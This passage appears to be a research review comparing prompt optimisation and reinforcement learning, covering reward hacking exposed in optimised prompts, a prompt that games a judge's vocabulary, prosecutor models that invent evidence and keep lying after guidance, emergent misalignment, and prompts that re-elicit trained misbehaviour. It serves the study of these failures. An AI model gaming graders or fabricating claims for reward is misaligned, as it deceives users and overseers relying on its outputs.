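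The timing of sanitising also matters. If a developer rejects every candidate that mentions a hack and lets the search continue, the search will favour prompts that earn the same reward through innocent-looking wording. The leftover phrases show that such wording exists. Sanitising once, after the search has ended, avoids this problem. The weights should also stay fixed afterwards, because *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that written guidance can lose its effect under further reinforcement learning.

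### What the prompt leaves out

In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA also makes a few large changes, whereas reinforcement learning makes many small ones. The shortfall also limits what people can learn from reading the prompt, because a trained model that earns more than a prompted one has learned something the prompt doesn't contain, which could be another hack. In soft-prompt experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, written instructions reproduced very little of what training had changed, which suggests that a prompt can leave out a lot.

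Biddulph and Carroll closed part of the reward gap by training a teacher model with reinforcement learning and showing GEPA examples of its answers while GEPA optimised a prompt for the original model. GEPA's results improved even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning, so the method could help to explain a trained model whose reasoning is unreadable, or one that writes none. GEPA searches for a prompt that makes the original model act more like the teacher, and that prompt partly describes what the teacher learned in training.

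Readers of the paper suggested ways to study whatever this description misses. The simplest was to repeat the search with different random seeds and check whether it finds the same strategy. A strategy that recurs across seeds is more likely to result from the reward than from chance in a single run.

A more ambitious suggestion was to run the trained model and the prompted model on the same inputs and compare their activations, the numbers each network computes internally. Researchers could average the differences and analyse them with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label. They could instead train a LoRA adapter to reproduce what the prompt lacks and analyse the adapter. If either analysis revealed a strategy missing from the prompt, they could add it and run GEPA again.

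The reader who proposed this loop argued that it avoids the well-known danger that training a model against an interpretability tool can teach the model to evade the tool. The loop uses the tool's findings only to improve the prompt. The argument holds as long as nobody uses those findings to retrain the weights.

Another reader compared the method to imitative generalisation, a proposal to have machines search for written hypotheses that people can judge and use. The reader thought the idea was promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no experiments on it. Readers also suggested caching the sanitised prompt or distilling it into the model's weights to save money.

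An optimised prompt may also omit hacks that the model already used before the search began, because the optimiser has no reason to write them down. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, where the instructions asked for ruthless self-criticism but the model often wrote none. Biddulph and Carroll fixed it by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They say that anyone testing what a reward encourages may need to start with a model that doesn't already hack. That could be difficult with current commercial models, which have usually been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

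Despite these gaps, the method looks useful for checking a reward before training on it. A developer can run GEPA, read the winning prompt and fix any flaw it exploits. The fix for Hinted MMLU is to remove the accidental hints from the data, and the fix for Word Chain is to strip the model's commentary from the response before grading. The prompt doesn't have to match reinforcement learning for this purpose, because one readable exploit is enough to justify a fix. Finding no exploit is weaker evidence about the reward, because reinforcement learning may still find one.

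The prompts can also reveal ordinary incentives. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often told the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a reward criterion for suggesting that the user talk to a human.

### Whether prompts are less prone to hacking

Prompts can change a model in fewer ways than training can, so one might hope that prompt optimisation has fewer exploits within reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows with a small calculation why this depends on the flaw. The calculation involves no language model. It assumes a system with five possible outputs, each with a starting probability and a true reward, and two flawed scorers:

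| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A gives its highest scores to outputs d and e, which are poor and rare. Scorer B greatly overrates a, which is worthless and already the most common output. The average true reward starts at 0.31.

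In the calculation, a stand-in for training can move probability freely among the five outputs, while a stand-in for prompting can only move it along one fixed direction, up to a limit. With scorer A, the training stand-in first raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimisation continues and probability shifts to e. The prompting stand-in can't put as much probability on e, and it ends with a true reward of 0.60.

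With scorer B, the limit gives no protection, because the prompting stand-in only has to make a common output more common. Doing so raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 and lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. The exact figures depend on how the two stand-ins are defined, but one counterexample shows that a restricted method isn't always safer. Sycophancy may resemble the scorer B case, since chatbots already tend to agree with their users.

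*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes a hack in a production system that searched for defects. A revised prompt adopted the preferred vocabulary of a judge model, which raised the rate at which the judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not change. A reviewer could easily mistake an instruction to use certain terms for a sensible house style. Corrupted feedback can also show up in an optimised prompt, for instance when wrong labels lead the optimiser to delete correct rules.

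Another safeguard is a canary, a test item whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons about the task in the normal way shouldn't produce that answer, so a response that matches it suggests that the system may have had access to the answer key. The match could also be a coincidence, and a more selective hack might not trigger the canary. This check depends on outputs, so it works equally well for prompts and trained weights.

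### Text that people can't read

Biddulph and Carroll's method needs prompts in ordinary language. A soft prompt can be turned into words by replacing each of its vectors with the word whose embedding is nearest, but *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) showed that those words can be completely misleading. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts to solve one task while keeping the vectors close to a text chosen in advance, which could describe a different task. Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the best soft prompt of the same length.

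This is possible because each word is the nearest neighbour of a region of vectors, and two vectors in the same region can affect the model very differently. Training only has to find a vector in the region with the right effect, so the nearest words don't reliably show what a soft prompt has captured. The mismatch was greater in larger models.

Prompts made of real words can be opaque as well, as AutoPrompt's strings were. A search can even produce an opaque substitute for a readable prompt. It collects outputs d₁, d₂ and so on that the model gives with the readable prompt, and then looks for another string p that makes those outputs as probable as possible:

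maximise over p: Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

This expression doesn't reward readability, so the resulting prompt is often a jumble. *Evil twins are not that evil* examines such machine-made prompts for six language models and finds them partly intelligible. The last token often makes sense and strongly affects the output. A small share of the earlier tokens can be deleted and are probably there only because the search fixes the prompt's length.

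GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them, and language models normally write in ordinary language. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely uninterpretable prompt, and they don't expect it to unless someone trains the model to write illegibly. They also suggest using reinforcement learning to make that model a better optimiser. If its reward depended only on its prompts' scores, training would not reward readability, so a developer would have to monitor readability or include it in the reward.

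### Readable text with unexpected effects

A prompt in plain English can still have an effect that nobody would predict from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA with the reward reversed, so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. GEPA could add irrelevant information such as trivia, but the prompt could not contradict the task and had to keep everything needed to solve it. They ran the search on problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2022 to 2024, then tested the resulting prompt on AIME-2025 with GPT-5 Mini, which attempted each of the 30 problems five times.

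GPT-5 Mini got 114 of 150 attempts right (76 per cent) with the original prompt, but only 15 (10 per cent) with GEPA's prompt. GEPA's prompt added remarks that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the world's longest river, and that many mammals sleep with one eye open.

Both prompts asked the model to end with its answer in a fixed format, shown with the words "final answer" in angle brackets as a placeholder. When the prompt included the trivia, GPT-5 Mini ended most responses by copying the placeholder instead of filling it in, so it may have solved many of the problems without reporting the answers. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of the distracting trivia and the literal format rule, since the same rule caused no such drop in the original prompt.

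A careful editor would probably have deleted the trivia as irrelevant, and Biddulph and Carroll's shortening method should remove it too. Being able to read the prompt would then have helped to repair it, even though nobody could have foreseen the failure. The editor would have had less reason to change the placeholder, which is a common way to show a format and had worked before.

The trivia prompt also shows why a limit on the size of an edit is a poor safeguard. For changes in behaviour, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives a real limit. Let g be the average amount by which the scorer overstates the true reward, and let M be the width of the range in which its errors lie. If d is the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the original, then

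change in g ≤ M × √(d / 2)

If both rewards run from 0 to 1, the scorer's error lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2. A divergence of 0.02 then allows the overstatement to grow by at most 2 × √0.01 = 0.2. The KL penalty in GRPO acts on d, so it can help keep this limit low. Capping how many words an optimiser may change doesn't control d, because a few added sentences can alter the end of most answers. Developers can still cap the edits to make them easier to review, but they should also measure how the model's behaviour changes on a separate set of inputs.

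The finished prompt also gives little information about why the search made each edit. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues describe reflective optimisers such as GEPA as black boxes. When they gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for the GSM8K arithmetic problems, optimisation lowered accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. A model that reads failed attempts can misdiagnose them and write a fluent but mistaken revision.

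Their alternative, VISTA, splits GEPA's single step into two. It first proposes labelled hypotheses about what is causing the errors, then rewrites the prompt to address them. A person can compare each hypothesis with the failed attempts before accepting the edit.

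## Setting conduct by instruction and by training

Most of the experiments so far score a model on whether it gets a task right. Developers also use prompts and training to set conduct, meaning how a model behaves across many kinds of request, such as what it talks about, whether it is honest and which methods it avoids. A high score on the target behaviour is not enough here, because the change may also make other answers worse, spread to situations where nobody wanted it, or disappear when the instruction is removed.

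### Making a model express a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and finetuning with a third option, activation steering. Activation steering edits the numbers the network computes as it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector at one layer, and leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. The simplest version, DiffMean, averages those numbers over texts that express a concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference. Another version takes its vector from a sparse autoencoder.

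The benchmark uses sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. For prompting, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, which goes before the user's request. For finetuning, the model trains on 72 responses that express the concept. The adapted model then answers ordinary requests, and a judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

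score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the user's question therefore earns nothing, and one with c = 2, r = 1 and f = 2 earns 1.5. These are the average scores:

| Method | Type | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | finetuning | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
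| Full finetuning | finetuning | 0.68 | not run | 0.68 |
| LoRA | finetuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | steering | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DiffMean | steering | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | steering | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as finetuning, although it learns small edits to the model's activations instead of its weights. ReFT-r1 is their own steering method. They ran full finetuning on only 20 concepts.

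Prompting leads only on the larger model and ties with LoReFT on the smaller one. A plausible reason is that prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which improves with size, whereas both models had the same 72 training examples. Neither method was at its best, since nobody searched for the highest-scoring prompt and 72 examples is a small training set.

Work from 2026 supports the ranking, with some exceptions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) re-ran the prompts on the 9B model and got a score of 1.079, with instructions averaging 93 tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score when their features have better labels, but still fall short of prompting.

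The clearest challenge is a steering method that copies prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. This fits the equation for a single attention head, in which a prefix's share of attention varies from token to token. Ordinary steering pushes every token equally, but their method learns a separate strength for each one. It scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting on the same concepts. They also list a version of LoRA trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which beat prompting on the 2B model (0.793) but not on the 9B model (0.631).

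AxBench checks only relevance and fluency for side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Once they counted these, no steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage elsewhere. Their results for the 2B model show a similar trade-off for finetuning, on the same scale of 0 to 2:

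| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Full finetuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 |

Finetuning put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did, but the answers strayed further from the question. A fixed prompt template did worse than a tailored instruction on both measures. When requests were in four other languages, the tailored prompt kept all of its overall effect, while LoRA kept 92 per cent and full finetuning 68 per cent.

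A good instruction is hard to improve on for simple requests of this kind. But the model loses nothing by mentioning a bridge, and nothing in AxBench rewards it for disobeying.

### An instruction opposed by a reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* covers the harder case, using criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a juror model to convict. The prosecutor is supposed to draw on a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model can spot invented claims by checking the list. The juror reports a probability of conviction after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The judge also looks for 42 persuasion strategies, of which the study classes 11 as misaligned, including false information, threats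 and impersonating an authority.

With this reward, 100 steps of GRPO made the prosecutors much more persuasive and much less honest. Against a stubborn juror, which starts at a probability of 0.1, Qwen3-4B had raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After training, both averaged 0.86. Invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Both models also invented more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, neither of which was included in training.

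The researchers then added definitions of the acceptable and forbidden strategies to the prosecutor's prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, this guidance reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 13.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The effect faded during training, even though the guidance stayed in the prompt. The models still identified the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning, but used them in their arguments.

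This follows from GRPO's formula. Every attempt in a group has the same prompt, so the guidance can't raise one attempt's advantage above another's. It only affects which attempts the model makes. Suppose three attempts obey the rules and raise the juror's belief by 0.4, while a fourth invents a witness and raises it by 0.8. Only the fourth has a positive advantage, so training makes the lie more likely even though the guidance forbids it.

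Finetuning the models on 614 games without misaligned strategies before reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5.4-mini had supplied the games, misaligned strategies were 45.1 per cent less common for Qwen3-4B and 16.4 per cent less common for Qwen3-8B at the start of reinforcement learning. Training on persuasion alone then removed much of this benefit, though these models still behaved better than the originals at the same step. A reward that ignores a rule can therefore undo it whether the developer put the rule in the prompt or trained it into the weights.

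Changing the reward helped most. The researchers kept the guidance in the prompt and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the judge found. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 55.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The falls were larger, at 72.1 and 60.5 per cent, when the models had first trained on GPT-5.4-mini's games.

With the penalty, the prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by 27.3 and 26.0 per cent, or by 31.0 and 48.5 per cent with the clean games, compared with about 76 and 132 per cent under the original reward. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because it applies only once per type of strategy, so inventing six claims is penalised no more than inventing one. In the example above, the lying attempt would still score 0.5 after the penalty, more than the honest ones.

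As another remedy, the researchers trained the models to recognise invented claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. A model can classify a claim as false and still make it when doing so earns more reward.

How well the penalty worked is uncertain, because the same Qwen model played the juror, detected the strategies and set the penalties. Some of the improvement may come from tricks that this model doesn't detect. All the penalised models also had the guidance in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the guidance contributed.

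### When a narrow lesson spreads

In the persuasion games, bad conduct spread to other attempts at persuasion. Finetuning can spread it much further. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models finetuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that finetuning on secure code had no such effect.

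Other training data can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Some questions bring out far more misalignment than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which ones from how the model responded internally to each question before finetuning.

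Supervised finetuning raises the probability of the example answers, but many different changes to the weights would do that. For example, a model trained on insecure code could learn to write it only when asked for code, or it could shift towards a generally malicious character who would write such code. A control experiment supports the second explanation. When the users in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class, the training answers were the same but the broad misalignment did not appear in the original tests.

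Adding good examples to the finetuning data can hide the problem rather than remove it. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, at most 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When they repeated the questions with a system prompt requesting answers in the form of a Python string, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned with only 20 per cent insecure code in the training data.

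Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code alone still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python prompt, mostly on two of the eight questions. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed this.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out once training is over. Two teams published the method in October 2025. In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. After training in which every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English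 when the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The training objective could explain this. If the model gives the next token of the example answer a probability P, training pushes up that token's internal score with a force proportional to 1 − P. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − P from 0.95 to 0.05, so the push is one nineteenth as strong. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

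Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training also protect against it better, as this account predicts. In four of five cases the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat on coding tests, yet such instructions still reduced cheating when used during training, so the account is incomplete. The method is also sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of users much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

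Finetuning a model with a system prompt can make a behaviour rare when the prompt is absent, but the behaviour can return when the prompt is restored. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten more models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, three did so at most 1 per cent of the time, and one was a clear failure. With the prompt restored, all the models except the clear failure claimed to be Hitler almost every time.

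Misaligned answers to general questions followed the same pattern less strongly. They fell from 11 to 6 per cent without the training prompt and rose to 13 per cent with it. Similar prompts, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could also bring the character back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that do this most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces, though they need not be close to it in meaning.

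Refinements narrow the trigger without removing it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), adding clean examples to the training data lowered the average leakage of the unwanted trait in all 36 comparisons with the basic method, and 33 of the differences were statistically clear. Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, instead of another model's, reduced misalignment under the original training prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. A similar test with Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit.

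Inoculation can also work with reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly every attempt while the inoculation instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. If the prompt forbids cheating and the reward favours it, as in the persuasion games, training teaches the model to break a rule. If the prompt permits cheating, the same behaviour follows the prompt, so training teaches the model less about how to behave without that prompt. The persuasion study did not test a prompt that permitted cheating.

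In other work, cited by *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), inoculation only partly prevented reward hacking under reinforcement learning. The paper also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so its remaining weaknesses matter outside small experiments.

### Reach, persistence and reversal

An instruction can affect only answers generated with it in the context. Removing it from a model with fixed weights restores the old behaviour exactly, and a developer can edit one sentence without changing the rest of the prompt. Instructions are also easy to defeat, because the user's text enters the same context. Heyman and Vandeputte note that an attacker can write text that overrides the developer's instructions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) adds that a prompt often can't fully displace a model's default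 behaviour, especially when the new behaviour is far from anything in its training.

Training affects a model's answers even when the context contains no instruction, so it suits conduct that should hold whatever the user types. Its effects aren't permanent, however, and later finetuning for an unrelated task can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. A developer who finetuned with a LoRA adapter can switch it off to recover the original model, provided the original weights still exist, but this also discards the adapter's useful changes.

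Removing a single trait from trained weights is harder. The 10,000 good conversations removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, but this required another round of training, which can cause losses of its own. Steering is quicker but less effective. For the Llama model trained on risky financial advice, adding an honesty vector reduced misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the version.

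Finetuning also changes what a prompt does. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 models finetuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or models trained on secure code. Developers therefore need to recheck a system prompt after finetuning. The tests should include prompts that resemble the training data in format and wording, even if they look harmless or say the opposite.

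## Training the prompt and the weights together

Finetuning changes how a model responds to a prompt, so a prompt that worked well before training may not work well afterwards. One remedy is to keep optimising both the prompt and the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) do this with Fast-Slow Training, which alternates GEPA on the prompt with reinforcement learning on the weights. The prompt is "fast" because a rewrite takes effect at once, and the weights are "slow" because each update changes them only a little. Agrawal worked on both GEPA and Fast-Slow Training, so GEPA's results in the comparison are unlikely to be due to inexperience with the method.

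### One cycle

Each cycle covers six steps of reinforcement learning, usually with 32 problems per step. Before the first step, GEPA runs on the cycle's problems or a sample of them. The current model attempts the problems, and GPT-5.2 reads the traces and proposes small edits to the prompts. GEPA then returns four or eight prompts from the Pareto front instead of the single best prompt.

The prompts stay fixed for the next six steps while the weights change. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts, so with eight prompts it makes one attempt under each. All eight attempts form one group for calculating advantages, as in GRPO. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt, given the prompt that produced it. After the six steps, GEPA starts again from the existing prompts with the slightly changed model.

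Frequent prompt updates helped. When Tiwari and colleagues lengthened the cycle between updates from 6 steps to 48, accuracy fell from 42.8 to 39.9 per cent on CodeIO, where the model predicts what a Python function returns. GEPA's share of all rollouts also fell, from 41.6 to 6.0 per cent, so longer cycles may suit developers whose rollouts are expensive. Keeping edits small also helped. With one prompt per cycle, allowing GPT-5.2 to rewrite the prompt from scratch gave 39.85 per cent, barely above the 39.65 per cent from reinforcement learning alone. Small edits reached 41.10 per cent on half the search budget.

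### Why mix prompts in one group

GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem under its usual prompt, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 85 per cent of the time. If each attempt instead uses a different prompt, and one of those prompts raises the chance to 50 per cent while the other seven leave it at 2, all eight will fail only about 43 per cent of the time. When exactly one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38, so training reinforces an answer that the model would rarely have produced under its usual prompt.

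This effect was strongest on an artificial path-finding task. The model receives a list of links between numbered points and must find the route between two of them. It has 25 branches to choose from at the start and gets no credit for a partly correct route. Before training, the model solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts at each. With reinforcement learning alone, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, they began to appear around step 50, because GEPA could use information about where a route had gone wrong to write advice that helped the model solve a few problems.

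Tiwari and colleagues suggest that mixed groups also help by indicating during training which prompt led to the better answer. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because training can't make all the answers to one prompt more probable when their probabilities have to add up to 1. If every attempt under a good prompt receives the same bonus, its effects roughly cancel out over many attempts. The useful signal comes from the difference between good and bad answers to the same prompt, and the other prompts mainly provide a baseline for measuring it.

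Experiments gave mixed results on whether to compare attempts across prompts or only within each prompt. With two prompts on CodeIO, comparing all eight attempts together scored 40.65 per cent, while comparing them only within each prompt scored 39.30. On HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the HoVer retrieval task, comparing within each prompt scored higher, at 20.5 against 19.8. With eight prompts and eight attempts, each prompt has only one attempt, so attempts can only be compared across prompts.

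### Prompt only, weights only and both

The main experiments used CodeIO, HoVer-hard and a set of mathematics problems called Polaris. Qwen3-8B was the model for the first two. It already did too well on the mathematics, so Tiwari and colleagues finetuned an earlier, less trained version of it for that task. They compared how many training steps each method needed to reach reinforcement learning's best score. They also fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy and read off the level at which the curve flattens, as an estimate of the run's ceiling:

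| Task | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total rollouts | Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning | Fitted ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times | 51% | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 16% | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times | 51% | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The saving in rollouts is smaller than the saving in steps because GEPA uses rollouts of its own. On CodeIO, each step also took about twice as long, so a threefold reduction in steps shortened training by about a third. Reusing GEPA's rollouts in the reinforcement learning phase can recover some of that time.

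The measured scores are a more cautious guide than the fitted ceilings, and they include GEPA on its own:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7 | 22.9 |

On HoVer-hard, reinforcement learning's best checkpoint scored 19.7, above the ceiling of 17.3 estimated from a fitted curve. Neither figure is exact, because the curve passes through the middle of noisy scores and the best checkpoint's score is partly due to luck. But Fast-Slow Training's measured lead is 3.2 points, less than half the 7.7-point gap between the two methods' estimated ceilings. On CodeIO, the measured lead is 2.3 points and the gap between the ceilings is 4.4.

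A shorter run with the larger Qwen3-32B on HoVer-hard has a similar problem. Fast-Slow Training was still improving at the end, so Tiwari and colleagues set its ceiling no lower than its best score, 22.3. They put reinforcement learning's ceiling at 19.9, although it had already reached 21.0. The ceilings differ by 2.4 points, but the best scores differ by only 1.3. The saving in steps is clearer, since Fast-Slow Training matched reinforcement learning's best score at step 140, while reinforcement learning took until step 280 to reach it.

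The prompt and the weights contributed different amounts on each task. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6 without the evolved prompt, the evolved prompt scored 10.6 with the original weights, and the two together scored 21.2. On mathematics, almost all the gain came from the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because the model they prepared for mathematics was worse at following instructions. The small gain from the prompt also fits GEPA's weaker results on mathematics in the six-task comparison.

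On CodeIO, weights trained with Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1 per cent with their evolved prompt and 25.1 per cent without it, while weights trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1 per cent without an evolved prompt. A developer who uses Fast-Slow Training therefore has to deploy the prompt with the weights and keep paying for its tokens. The evolved prompts are long lists of warnings, such as an instruction never to insert made-up numbers. On HoVer, Tiwari and colleagues tried to distil the evolved prompt's effect into the weights without using the reward. The distilled weights scored higher than the prompt alone but well below Fast-Slow Training.

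This dependence could also complicate sanitisation. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, deleting a hack from the prompt usually reduced the hacking because the weights had never changed. Weights trained alongside such a prompt might keep part of the behaviour after the hack is deleted, though Tiwari and colleagues did not test this.

### Drift from the original model

Reinforcement learning can move a model a long way from its original behaviour, which may make it lose old skills or struggle to learn new ones. Tiwari and colleagues measured this drift as the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. At the same accuracy, Fast-Slow Training caused up to 70 per cent less drift than reinforcement learning alone on CodeIO, HoVer and a set of multiple-choice physics questions. On mathematics, the two methods caused about the same amount.

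The reduction also appeared when a judge model scored open-ended medical answers instead of checking them against a known solution. After 500 steps, the open model OLMo-3-7B scored 77.9 per cent with a KL divergence of 0.059, against 74.6 per cent and 0.071 for reinforcement learning alone. These tests measured accuracy with the evolved prompt but divergence without it, so the divergence figures leave out any change in behaviour that the prompt causes. Divergence may be low partly because the weights by themselves have learned less of the task, as the CodeIO scores suggest. Inoculation prompting similarly makes trained behaviour depend on a prompt.

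### Learning the next task

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether training on one task makes a second harder to learn. They first trained models on mathematics or physics, using either Fast-Slow Training or reinforcement learning alone, then gave every model 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. After physics, the Fast-Slow model reached 24.2 per cent and was still improving, while the model trained only with reinforcement learning reached 19.9 per cent. After mathematics, the Fast-Slow model learned about as well as one with no earlier task, but the model trained only with reinforcement learning fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there.

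Tiwari and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller drift. The mathematics runs don't fit that explanation well, because the two methods had drifted about equally there, yet the later difference was largest. A fall to zero within 40 steps also looks more like a breakdown in training than slow learning. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would help show whether the fall is a general property of reinforcement learning.

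In another test, a single run switched task every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO to physics. The model learned HoVer under both methods. During the CodeIO stage, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 18.5 to 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning then partly recovered on physics.

Several control runs help to explain the CodeIO result. These were the scores on CodeIO at the end of all three stages:

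| Method | CodeIO after all three stages |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| With 20% of each batch from earlier tasks | 19.1 |
| With a small KL penalty | 20.2 |
| With one GEPA search at each change of task | 34.2 |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

Using a single new prompt at each change of task accounts for about two thirds of Fast-Slow Training's improvement over plain reinforcement learning, but it requires knowing when the task changes, which Fast-Slow Training does not. The KL penalty was too light to rule out drift as a cause, but its failure doesn't support the drift explanation either. A simpler possibility is that the prompt helps the model solve enough CodeIO problems for reinforcement learning to have correct answers to reinforce.

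All of these methods kept their HoVer scores between 44 and 46 per cent, so the sequence shows no difference in forgetting. The evidence that Fast-Slow Training helps with new tasks is stronger than the evidence that it protects old ones. With the tasks in the opposite order, Fast-Slow Training again did much better on CodeIO (37.1 against 23.8), but reinforcement learning did better on HoVer, the last task (49.0 against 45.6).

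### One after the other

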